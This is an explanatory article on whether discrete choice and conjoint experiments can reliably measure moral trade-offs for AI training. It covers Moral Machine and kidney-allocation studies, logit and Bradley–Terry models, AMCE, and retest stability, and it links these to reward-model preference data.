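# Can choice experiments reliably measure moral trade-offs for AI training?

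## What choice experiments are and why AI developers use them

A discrete choice experiment is a survey method for measuring how much weight people give to different considerations when they choose. Suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and has one elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years and has no dependants. Which of them should receive the kidney? *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study that used a fuller version of this question, and participants split almost evenly. We can learn little from a single answer about why someone chose it. Someone who picks Patient A may care about the dependant, but in the full version Patient A had also waited two years longer, which may have been the reason instead.

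Researchers call each such question a choice task. The features that describe the patients are called attributes, and the values an attribute can take are its levels. Boerstler and colleagues used five attributes in this study: years of life gained (0, 5, 10, 20 or 25), elderly dependants (none to three), years on the waiting list, hours of work the patient could manage afterwards, and obesity. Those levels combine into 2,880 possible patients and more than four million possible pairs. That is too many to ask anyone about, so researchers vary the levels from task to task, ask each person a few dozen questions, and fit a statistical model that gives every attribute a moral weight, meaning its estimated influence on the choice. The ratio of two weights is a trade-off rate. If ten extra life-years for one patient exactly offset one extra dependant for the other, the rate is ten life-years per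 dependant. Researchers can also use the weights to predict choices between patients no participant saw, which is much of the method's appeal to people designing algorithms.

A conjoint experiment looks almost the same as a discrete choice experiment to the person taking it. The name comes from marketing, where conjoint analysis often meant rating or ranking whole product profiles. Political scientists later adopted a version in which a computer draws the levels at random. *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (Louviere, Flynn and Carson, 2010) argued that traditional conjoint analysis conflicts with economic demand theory, whereas discrete choice experiments rest on random utility theory, in which each option's score includes random noise and a person picks the option with the highest score. The paper added that many self-described conjoint studies are really discrete choice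 experiments. The labels are still a poor guide to design, since the kidney study above drew most of its levels at random. The analysis is a more useful way to tell the methods apart. Choice modellers estimate weights inside a random utility model. Political scientists more often report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes shown.

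The statistics are older than either name. *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model* traces them from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" through Bradley and Terry and then Luce to the economist Daniel McFadden. According to *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care*, Louviere and Woodworth pioneered the experimental form, mainly in Australia from the late 1970s, and Propper brought it into health economics. Choice modellers came to moral questions late, and Chorus (2015), in *Models of moral decision making*, still found that they rarely paid explicit attention to the moral side of decisions.

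### Moral weights for machines

The largest moral choice experiment is the Moral Machine, a website that a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car about to crash, with two possible outcomes. One outcome spared a group of one to five characters and killed another group, and the other did the reverse. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome, and could not express indifference. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

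The website served dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six attributes: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number. Each of those twelve also randomly varied three more attributes, namely whether the car had to swerve, whether one group sat inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues computed AMCEs for all nine attributes. Age had one of the strongest effects, as participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

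Awad and colleagues wanted to know what the public expects because, in their view, people would refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they rejected. They did not tell governments to copy the results. The visitors had selected themselves, and the preference for the young conflicts with a 2017 rule of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which prohibits distinctions by age. Even so, researchers now use the human results as a benchmark for other machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts 10,000 generated dilemmas to language models and measures how far each model's nine effects are from the human ones. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine data to audit robots that run on language models.

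Kidney studies are closer to a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with one another. Algorithms from AI research arrange these swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Committees set the priorities these algorithms use, often ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive the priorities from a survey instead. They had 289 people compare eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs, and fitted a score to each profile. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It uses the scores only to choose among solutions of that size, because participants never compared one patient with two. In simulations, patients with the highest-scoring profile were matched nearly twice as often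 as patients with the lowest. Freedman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and advised against using their numbers in a real exchange.

Before running any choice tasks, Freedman and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people what a kidney policy ought to consider, and used the three most popular categories as attributes: age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. They dropped dependants, which came fourth with 18 mentions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which used kidney choices as a test case for aligning AI with people's moral views, included child dependants among its eight attributes, alongside life-years gained, past violent crimes and the chance of organ rejection. Dependants could therefore receive a weight only in the second study, regardless of what participants thought of them.

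*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI systems. Its 829 participants, in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, chose between two imaginary AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Each system had four ethical principles from a list of 11, such as privacy, transparency or dignity, and each person completed 11 tasks. The researchers argued that governments, companies and non-profit groups have published a great many ethics frameworks with little visible effect on how developers work. Because companies want users, evidence of what users want might influence them where moral theory has not. They also argued that a discrete choice experiment gives more reliable results than other surveys of stated preferences, because it makes people trade attributes against each other as they would in real life. They could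 not check this claim with their own experiment, because they generated every task at random and repeated none on purpose.

Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest and sustainability and solidarity lowest, but the differences were small. Judging by the log-likelihood that Carroll and colleagues report, their basic model typically assigned a probability of about 51% to the system a participant chose, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Disagreement among participants explains part of this, and sorting them into four groups raised the figure to about 53%. The largest group, 47% of the sample, showed a clear preference for only one principle, responsibility. Carroll and colleagues labelled these people "ethically disengaged" and suggested that they leave ethics to regulators, but careless clicking could produce much the same pattern. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the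 tasks offered only good things, so nobody had to accept a breach of privacy in return for something else.

### How paired comparisons train a language model

Developers of language models also collect choices, in far larger numbers and usually without calling this a choice experiment. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the next step. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. A human labeller marks the polite reply as better. The request, the preferred reply and the rejected reply make one record in a preference dataset.

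Developers use many such records to train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it until preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model then replaces the labellers. It scores the assistant's replies to new requests, and a further round of training (reinforcement learning) makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons themselves. Developers like paired comparisons because they are simple to collect and labellers don't have to rate how good a reply is in absolute terms.

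Training a reward model closely resembles running a choice experiment. Zeng and colleagues treat the labels as human choices and place them in the same literature on discrete choice. The usual statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model, a random utility model for pairs, which Freedman and colleagues also used to score kidney patients. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes fitting a reward model as estimating a choice model by maximum likelihood, a standard procedure in econometrics. In both cases, someone observes choices between a limited set of options, infers a hidden score, and applies the score to options that nobody has judged.

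In a choice experiment, each kidney patient is described by a short list of attributes that the researcher varies deliberately, so the effect of dependants can be separated from that of life-years. But the free-text replies that labellers compare can differ in tone, length, accuracy and moral stance all at once. If labellers prefer the polite reply to the student, they may be rewarding its politeness, its honesty or its usable draft. The reward model learns some mixture of these and outputs only a score, without a separate weight for each.

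Choice experiments and AI labelling also differ in whom they recruit, though less in practice than in theory. A choice experiment should ideally sample the citizens or patients whose values matter, but the Moral Machine took whoever visited its website, and Freedman and colleagues recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The instructions differ more. Labellers often apply a developer's rubric instead of their own opinion, so their choices show how well they followed the rubric. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers hired 3,603 people in five countries through a data-labelling platform and had to tell them explicitly to rely on personal preference.

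Some developers have begun to reintroduce attributes. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at OpenAI in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four replies to a contested request, then rated criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10. It holds that people who judge such replies are weighing competing values, such as empathy and directness. Yet OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier account of the same project, lists as a limitation that participants judged each difference in isolation, "without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Both descriptions can be true, because people who rank four replies have to balance their merits somehow, but the study did not ask them how far one principle should yield to another across cases, which is what a trade-off rate expresses.

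### Reliability, invariance and validity

Whether any of these choices can measure moral trade-offs depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. Reliability means that people repeat their answers, so that someone shown the same two patients next week picks the same one. As Boerstler and colleagues complain, most surveys of moral preferences for AI ask only once, so they cannot show whether this holds. Collecting more decisions does not solve the problem. The Moral Machine collected 40 million, but it drew its dilemmas from some 26 million possibilities, so a visitor would almost never meet the same one twice, and the data cannot show whether any visitor would decide the same way again. There is some reason to check, since OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* mentions that many of the teams OpenAI funded saw public opinion change often, even from day to day.

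Invariance means that answers stay the same when only the presentation changes, such as which patient appears on the left or whether life-years are listed above or below dependants. Researchers commonly shuffle these details so that order effects do not favour one patient on average, but shuffling does not show whether individuals reacted to the order. When a study shuffles between sessions, as the repeated kidney studies did, a participant who switches patients may have wavered or may have responded to the layout, and the count of switches does not separate the two.

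If people sometimes answer at random, all the fitted weights shrink towards zero but their ratios stay roughly the same, so a noisy group can still yield a usable trade-off rate. A framing effect, a change in answers caused by presentation alone, can push everyone in the same direction and change the ratio. A bigger sample then gives a more precise estimate of the distorted ratio.

Weights are valid if they represent what people value, and they can be invalid even when people give the same answers every time. A participant who tires of reading eight attributes might always give the kidney to whoever has waited longest. She would answer the same way next week or in a different layout, and the model would give dependants no weight, though she may care about them a lot. The wording of the question can also make the weights misrepresent what people value. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should*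 receive the kidney; Carroll and colleagues asked which AI system participants would *prefer* for their own treatment, loan or education, which is closer to a consumer's choice than to a moral judgement. Repeating the survey would expose neither problem, so researchers need other evidence of what people value. Keswani and colleagues, for example, asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the attributes and describe in their own words how they had decided.

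## How a set of choices becomes a set of moral weights

To get from participants' answers to moral weights, researchers assume a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the random utility model, in which the higher score wins. If life-years and dependants are the only attributes, each patient gets this score:

score = (weight per life-year × life-years gained) + (weight per dependant × dependants) + noise

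Suppose a life-year has a weight of 0.10 and a dependant a weight of 0.50. Patient A would gain 20 years from the transplant and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependant. Without noise, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.5, so everyone would choose A every time. Noise sometimes puts B ahead, and this happens more often the larger the noise is relative to the gap of 0.5.

The word "noise" covers different things. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) lists untrustworthy answers, inconsistent preferences and other unknown factors as reasons for uncertainty about scores. When researchers fit one set of weights to many people, the noise also includes disagreement between those people.

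### From percentages to weights

The most common version, the logit model, assumes that each patient's noise is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that leads to a simple formula. The chance that a participant chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

where S_A and S_B are the two scores before noise. A gap of 0.5 gives about 62%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

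For pairs, the Bradley–Terry model is the same formula written differently. It gives each patient a positive strength, and A's chance of being chosen is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If we take e^score as the strength, A has 7.39 and B has 4.48, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) is again 62%. Freedman and colleagues scored whole kidney profiles, so they did not have to assume that the effects of age, drinking and health add up. However, their eight scores cannot rank any other kind of patient. They also pooled everyone's answers. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that this assumes people's preferences are similar enough for one set of scores.

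To estimate weights, researchers use the formula in reverse, working from choices to weights. Suppose 73% of participants favour a patient who would gain 10 extra years when nothing else differs. The log-odds of 73%, ln(0.73/0.27), are about 1.0, so each year has a weight of 0.10. Suppose also that 62% choose A over B. Those log-odds are about 0.5, so B's dependant offsets half of A's ten-year advantage and has a weight of 0.50. The trade-off rate is 0.50 / 0.10, or five life-years per dependant. The model can then predict choices that participants were not asked to make. If A's advantage were only five years, participants would split evenly, and if it were 20 years, about 82% would choose A.

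Real studies have more attributes and many more tasks, and no set of weights reproduces every percentage exactly. Software therefore looks for the weights that make all the actual answers together most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

With three or more options, the logit formula divides each option's strength by the sum of all the strengths. Adding a Patient C who is just like B therefore lowers A's predicted share from 62% to 45%. But if 62% of participants always favour life-years and the rest always favour dependants, A should keep the 62% while B and C share the remainder. Betancourt explains the same problem with commuters who can drive or take a blue bus, and are then offered a red bus that is otherwise identical. Paired questions avoid this problem, but an algorithm that uses the weights to choose among many patients may not.

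### Weights are measured against the noise

Halving both weights, to 0.05 per life-year and 0.25 per dependant, shrinks the gap between A and B to 0.25, so only about 56% choose A. One dependant still counts as much as five life-years. We cannot determine from their choices whether participants with these weights care half as much about both attributes or care exactly as much as before but answer with twice the noise.

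The full formula in Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* multiplies every score by a scale parameter, which is large when the noise is small. As the scale approaches zero, the model gives every option the same chance, and as it grows without limit, the option with the higher score always wins. Researchers can estimate only the product of the scale and each weight from the data, so they customarily set the scale to 1. The difference between the two patients' noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.8, and a weight of 0.10 has meaning only relative to noise of that size.

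Comparing the raw weights of two groups is risky because the weights also depend on how consistently each group answers. Suppose doctors' answers yield 0.10 per life-year and 0.50 per dependant, while patients' answers yield 0.05 and 0.25. This doesn't show that patients care half as much about dependants, since they may have been less careful or found the questions harder. If the patients' weights were instead 0.05 and 0.50, both groups would have the same weight for dependants, but patients would be trading ten life-years for one dependant and doctors five.

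The same confusion arises between individuals. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that if some people's choices are noisier than others', each person's whole list of weights is multiplied by a personal factor. If a model ignores this factor, the differences it finds in people's values may partly be differences in attention. According to *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*, the resulting bias can be very large.

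Health researchers have known about the problem for years but have not always acted on it. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review which found that most published studies of differences in health preferences did not control for differences in noise. *Patient preferences in the treatment of hemophilia A*, which sorted 57 patients into groups by their choices, acknowledges that it did not separate differences in preference from differences in noise.

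Trade-off rates avoid this problem, because a common scale cancels when one weight is divided by another. Another solution is to report each attribute's share of the total weight. *Comparing patients’ and other stakeholders’ preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a study in eight European countries, did this after fitting a model that gives each respondent their own noise level. But shares depend on how widely the researcher lets each attribute vary. In the kidney example, a difference of ten life-years is worth 1.0 and a dependant 0.5, so dependants have a third of the total. If the researcher had let life-years vary by 30 instead, the same people's share for dependants would be a seventh.

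Even a trade-off rate is reliable only if the noise is the same from task to task. Suppose participants answer carefully when the patients differ only in life-years, but less consistently when one patient has more life-years and the other has more dependants, so that noise doubles in those tasks. Then 73% still choose the patient with ten extra life-years when nothing else differs, but only 56% choose A over B. Working backwards as before gives a weight of 0.10 for a life-year and 0.75 for a dependant, so the estimated rate is 7.5 life-years per dependant, when the participants' real rate is five.

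### What an average marginal component effect measures

Political scientists' usual alternative to weights is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) proposed it so that researchers would not need a theory of how people decide. In the kidney example, the effect of having one dependant in a single comparison is the share of people who would choose a patient with one dependant over a particular rival, minus the share who would choose the same patient over the same rival if the patient had no dependants. The AMCE is the average of this difference over all combinations of the patient's other attributes and the rival's attributes, and the researcher chooses how much each combination counts.

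Researchers don't need to ask about every combination of attributes if a computer draws the attributes at random. Patients with one dependant and patients with none are then alike on average in everything else, so researchers can subtract one group's winning rate from the other's to estimate the effect of having a dependant. The estimate is unbiased whether people weigh attributes, follow a strict order of priority or use a rule of thumb. However, Hainmueller and colleagues require that neither earlier tasks nor the order of the profiles affects people's answers. They suggest checking both, for instance by comparing results from the first task with results from later ones.

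An AMCE is a change in percentage points, not a weight, and its size depends on what else the researcher put in the survey. Suppose everyone has the weights from the worked example. In one survey, patients gain either 10 or 20 life-years and have either no dependants or one, all equally often. The logit formula then gives a dependant an AMCE of about 11 percentage points. In another survey, patients gain either 5 or 35 life-years. The larger gap in life-years decides many comparisons, so the dependant changes fewer choices and its AMCE drops to about 7 points, even though nobody's values have changed. Adding another attribute that people care about, such as past violent crimes, would also shrink the AMCE.

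In this simple example, dividing the AMCE of a dependant by the AMCE of a life-year gives about 4.9 years in both surveys, close to the true value of five. The ratio stays close to five because each profile's score is the sum of separate contributions from its attributes. When the importance of one attribute depends on another, the mix of profiles can change the conclusion.

de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found a real case. They reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of American political candidates. The original study showed every combination of 13 attributes equally often and found almost no effect of gender for candidates for Congress: being a woman changed the chance of winning by −0.09 percentage points. De la Cuesta and colleagues then weighted the profiles to resemble actual members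 of Congress. Women now had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. They found that 88% showed all levels of each attribute equally often, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their distribution. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended equal weighting as the default. The obvious alternative for a kidney algorithm is to match the mix of patients on the actual waiting list. The Moral Machine's large effect of age should also be read with caution, because it is an average over the dilemmas its designers chose to generate.

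An AMCE also averages over people, so it need not match the view of most of them. Suppose four participants in ten always choose the patient with more dependants and use life-years only to break ties. The other six always choose the patient with more life-years and break ties in favour of the patient without dependants. In the first of the two surveys above, the AMCE of a dependant would be +5 points, even though most participants would count a dependant against an otherwise equal patient. The minority outweighs the majority because it bases far more of its choices on dependants. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE, in theory and in practice, as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences about elections. Using it to summarise preferences about who gets a kidney partly answers the moral question of whether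 a small group that cares a lot should outweigh a large group that cares a little.

### What the model takes for granted

The AMCE does not describe how individuals trade one thing for another. Researchers who want a trade-off rate need the random utility model, which relies on assumptions about the people answering and usually scores each option with a weighted sum.

| The usual model assumes that | A participant who breaks the assumption |
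|---|---|
| enough of one attribute can make up for any loss in another | always favours a parent, however few years the parent would gain |
| the attributes' contributions add up | counts dependants only if they are young |
| noise is unrelated to the content of the task | answers hard cases more erratically than easy ones |
| presentation does not matter | leans towards the patient on the left |
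| each case can be judged alone | wants old and young patients to get fair shares over the year |
| a decisive answer always exists | thinks that neither patient has the better claim |

When one of these assumptions fails, the software still returns the best-fitting weights and their standard errors, which look like results from a model whose assumptions hold.

The assumption that weights add up is the easiest to examine, because researchers can ask people how they count. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which three people considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and two gave priority to patients whose dependants were young. A person might add 0.50 to the score of any patient with at least one dependant and nothing for a second or third. If the survey shows patients with none to three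 dependants, the best-fitting straight line through those values rises by only 0.15 per dependant. If each life-year adds 0.10, researchers would report that every dependant is worth 1.5 life-years, when this person values the first at five and each one after that at zero. Researchers can fix this by estimating a separate weight for each number of dependants, provided they suspect the problem.

A wrong assumption about how people decide can do more damage. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes an experiment in which people allocated kidneys based on just these two attributes, life expectancy and dependants. The researchers assumed that each participant picks the patient with the greater life expectancy with some fixed probability, and otherwise picks the one with more dependants, rather than comparing weighted sums. Under this rule, the size of the difference doesn't matter.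 If the probability is 62%, then 62% of participants would choose a patient with greater life expectancy over one with more dependants, whether the difference in life expectancy is ten years or twenty.

A logit model fitted to those two results reproduces both perfectly, with a weight of zero for life-years and −0.50 for dependants. These weights imply that participants are indifferent to life-years and hold dependants against a patient. In fact, participants chose the longer-lived patient most of the time and otherwise chose the patient with dependants. A third task in which the patients differed only in dependants would expose the mistake, because the negative weight would predict the wrong choice. Fitting the model to all three tasks by maximum likelihood would still produce two weights, but they would be a compromise that fitted none of the tasks well.

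Sometimes paired questions cannot reveal which decision process people are using. *Random regret and moral decision making* (Chorus, 2015) presents a model in which people try to minimise regret. Falling short of a rival option on one attribute causes more regret than an equal advantage on another attribute relieves. In a survey about electric vehicles, the regret model and the ordinary random utility model fitted the data almost equally well but predicted different winners in 7% of cases. With only two options, the regret model predicts exactly the same choices as the ordinary logit model, because regret on each attribute is ln(1 + e^x), where x is the weighted shortfall, and ln(1 + e^x) − ln(1 + e^−x) = x. A kidney study that only compared pairs of patients would therefore find the right weights whichever model was true, but it could not show how the same people would choose among five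 patients.

Modeling choices with a score implies the last two assumptions in the table. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, proved this by starting from a more general model. It describes a person with several priorities about how a whole decision rule should behave, who tallies the evidence for each option separately. The person is in conflict if the evidence is strong for both options, and indifferent if it is weak for both. The model is equivalent to a score-based random utility model, including Bradley–Terry, under two restrictions. Every priority must be applicable to each case without knowing how the rule treats other cases, and the thresholds for conflict and indifference must be zero, so that neither state can occur.

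In the worked example, five extra life-years against one dependant gives a score gap of zero, and so does 50 extra life-years against ten dependants. The formula predicts an even split both times, so the model doesn't distinguish between the two choices, even though a participant might care little about the first and agonise over the second.

### Two reviews of choice models for moral decisions

Choice modellers have twice reviewed whether their methods suit moral questions, and were less optimistic the second time. In the 2015 review, Chorus went through classical theories from economics and psychology and saw mainly an opportunity for choice modellers. Some of the theories he cites are hard to represent as a weighted sum, because people may follow a shortcut such as choosing the default, or react on intuition and find reasons afterwards. Whether they see a choice as moral may also depend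 on a cue, such as whether a question uses the word "lie" or the phrase "giving feedback". Chorus argued that choice modellers could handle these problems because they are experts at inferring decision rules from choices and their experiments are more sophisticated than those of moral psychologists. He proposed testing the competing rules against each other and looking for differences between people and situations.

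By 2023 few had done so, at least in health research. In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies, including 138 on moral decision-making and 55 on choice models. Every health study that used a choice model relied on a standard weighted sum, sometimes with curved effects. Only one also tried a different decision rule, a penalty for taboo trade-offs. They concluded that choice models of moral decisions "will likely lead to erroneous model outcomes and misguided policy recommendations".

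They give several reasons, some better than others. One is that random utility theory assumes self-interest, whereas moral choices follow norms about what is right. Chorus and two co-editors had made a similar point in 2021, writing that the field built its models for consumers, not for people trying to do the right thing. That history is accurate, but the formulas don't require selfishness. Someone choosing between two strangers can score each of them, and the logit model works the same way whatever the score represents.

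The other reasons are more serious. People may switch between decision rules depending on how a question is framed, and a model that assumes one fixed rule will then misdescribe many of them. Hypothetical questions may have too little at stake to show what people would really do. Choices alone also reveal little about a person's convictions or motives. These problems make error likely, but Smeele and colleagues infer this from a mismatch between the models and the psychology. They do not estimate how far any published moral weight is from the truth, which would require experiments that test the assumptions one at a time.

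They propose machine learning as a remedy because it can find patterns in choices without a formula fixed in advance. In the studies they reviewed, it often predicted choices better than the standard models. None of those studies dealt with health care, and Smeele and colleagues found that this research had not yet covered moral decisions, though their search ended in April 2021. They also warn that most such models are hard to interpret, which is a problem if the aim is to learn a trade-off rate.

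More flexible models can fix only some of the problems listed. A neural network can learn that only young dependants count, or that no number of life-years makes up for some other factor. But Flanigan and Si's proof covers any function that scores each option, however complicated. A network trained to score kidney patients from forced choices still treats each case as separate and every question as answerable, and so does a reward model that scores a chatbot's replies.

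## Whether people give the same answer twice

Noise in a choice model can come from people who disagree with one another or from individuals who contradict themselves. Researchers can separate the two only by asking the same people the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues did this in one set of kidney studies, and an overlapping group, Keswani and colleagues, did it in a second set with many more participants.

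### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies on the survey platform Prolific. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session and could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers designed three to be easy and three to be controversial. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the attributes to make the repeats harder to notice.

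The first study used four attributes with three levels each: decades of life gained, child dependants, alcoholic drinks per day and past serious crimes. The second was the five-attribute study that the opening example came from. In the first study, 17 of the 30 recruits answered all 600 questions, and in the second, 29 of 82 did. The researchers analysed everyone who had answered at least 300, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

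Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated task that match that person's most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on each easy pair, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three controversial ones. In the first study, stability was 95.3%, 93.9% and 89.7% on the pairs meant to be controversial, but only the last pair really divided participants.

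The opening example, which set ten extra years of life against a dependant and a longer wait, was one of the controversial pairs. Participants' answers split 53% to 47%. Random answers would have produced a similar split, but the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the split came from people disagreeing with each other rather than changing their own answers. Consistency ranged widely, from participants who never changed their answer to others who chose each patient half the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

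Carelessness does not explain the changes well. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the pair just described. The number of differences between the patients was not decisive either, since participants were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed on all five attributes, as the three controversial pairs did.

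The best explanation was that people changed their answers on close calls. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with larger gaps changed their answers less often (rank correlation 0.54). The method partly creates this link, because the researchers fitted the model's weights to all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so someone who kept switching on a pair would tend to get a small score gap for it. Keswani and colleagues later avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to pairs that did not repeat, and found the same link.

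### A larger sample and four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues asked participants to complete five sessions of 60 tasks, on average about 45 hours apart, and described each patient by eight attributes. Again, six pairs were repeated, each appearing twice per session. In two pairs, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other; in two, two attributes favoured each patient and the other four were equal; and in two, four attributes favoured each patient. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when seven attributes favoured one patient.

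These figures cover only the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions. Of the 1,410 who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks and 132 completed all five sessions. People who keep coming back to a repetitive survey are probably more careful than those who leave, so the general public's answers may be less stable than these results suggest. The same applies to the earlier studies, which also accepted only Prolific users with an approval rating of at least 98%.

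The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how far the models agreed in their predictions (model stability). They then divided participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | relied increasingly on their most important attribute |
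| stable | unstable | 49 | did the same, but started with more complex models |
| unstable | stable | 55 | kept using many attributes, with little change |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | kept using many attributes, but changed their relative importance |

Keswani and colleagues infer three mechanisms from this: simplification in the first two groups, inconsistent answers from a largely unchanged model in the third, and a real change in how people weigh the attributes in the fourth. Developers who train an AI on such answers should prefer the early ones if people simplify because they are tired, but the later ones if people simplify because they have worked out what they think. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone do not show which is happening.

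The stable and unstable groups are less reliable than they appear in the table. A median split labels about half of any sample unstable, even if everyone is very consistent. The formula for model stability also adds up the agreement between each session and the next, so five sessions give four terms but three give only two. People who did fewer sessions would therefore tend to land in the unstable half unless the researchers adjusted for this, and the paper describes no adjustment.

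The evidence for reweighting has a similar weakness. In the fourth group, a measure of change in the attributes' importance rose steeply from session to session (a correlation of 0.74). The measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can never fall. It would rise even for a person whose values never changed, because a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers comes out slightly different each time.

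### From stability to retest agreement

Most other studies report retest agreement, the chance that two answers by the same person to the same task are identical. It is lower than response stability. Suppose a participant gives her usual answer with probability s every time, regardless of what she answered before. Two of her answers match if both are the usual one or both are the other one:

retest agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

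With a stability of 86%, this gives 0.74 + 0.02, or about 76%.

The formula holds only if each answer is independent of the others, given the person's usual answer. If someone changes her mind once, halfway through ten sessions, her answers in consecutive sessions match eight times out of nine, but the formula predicts that only half will match, because her stability is 50%. Memory would also make answers dependent, since a participant who recognises a pair may repeat her earlier answer.

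Applying the formula to average stability understates how consistent people are. If half the participants are 100% stable and the other half 72%, average stability is 86%. Retest agreement is then 100% in the first half and 60% in the second, or 80% overall. Boerstler and colleagues found that stability varied about as much as in this example, so retest agreement on their controversial pairs was probably close to 80%.

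A smaller error works in the other direction. Researchers identify a person's usual answer after seeing the responses, so even someone who answers by tossing a coin will look somewhat stable. Such a person's average stability would be 59% over 20 repetitions, the number shown to participants who finished the second study, and 66% over six, the minimum in the study by Keswani and colleagues. The 6–20% instability in the Keswani study corresponds to a retest agreement of roughly 70–90%.

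### Unstable answers do not require unstable weights

A random utility model predicts that people will sometimes answer the same question differently even if their values never change. In the earlier worked example, a participant facing a score gap of 0.5 chooses the patient with more life-years 62% of the time, so if she answers the question twice, her answers match only 53% of the time. The match rate rises to 79% with a gap of 2 and 99% with a gap of 5. Most changes should therefore happen on close calls, as both kidney studies found.

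In this model, random noise would produce a link between instability and how difficult a person finds the choice. Keswani and colleagues cite this link to argue that instability is "not just 'random noise'", but to show that the weights have changed, researchers need evidence that noise could not produce.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each session of each participant, used it to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients, and counted how often two models of the same person agreed. In the second study, they agreed on average 80% or 83% of the time, depending on the type of model, compared with 73% or 78% for models of different participants. Some disagreement is inevitable, because 60 answers do not pin down a model exactly. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who always choose the patient who has waited longer, breaking ties by number of dependants,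 and so on. Models of the same simulated person agreed 89% of the time.

The researchers took the gap between 80–83% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated people never make mistakes. A person with fixed weights whose answers were somewhat noisy would also score below 89%, because noise makes the fitted models less precise. A better comparison would have used simulated people with fixed weights who contradict themselves as often as the real participants do. Without that comparison, the gap shows only that real participants are less consistent than simulated people who never make mistakes.

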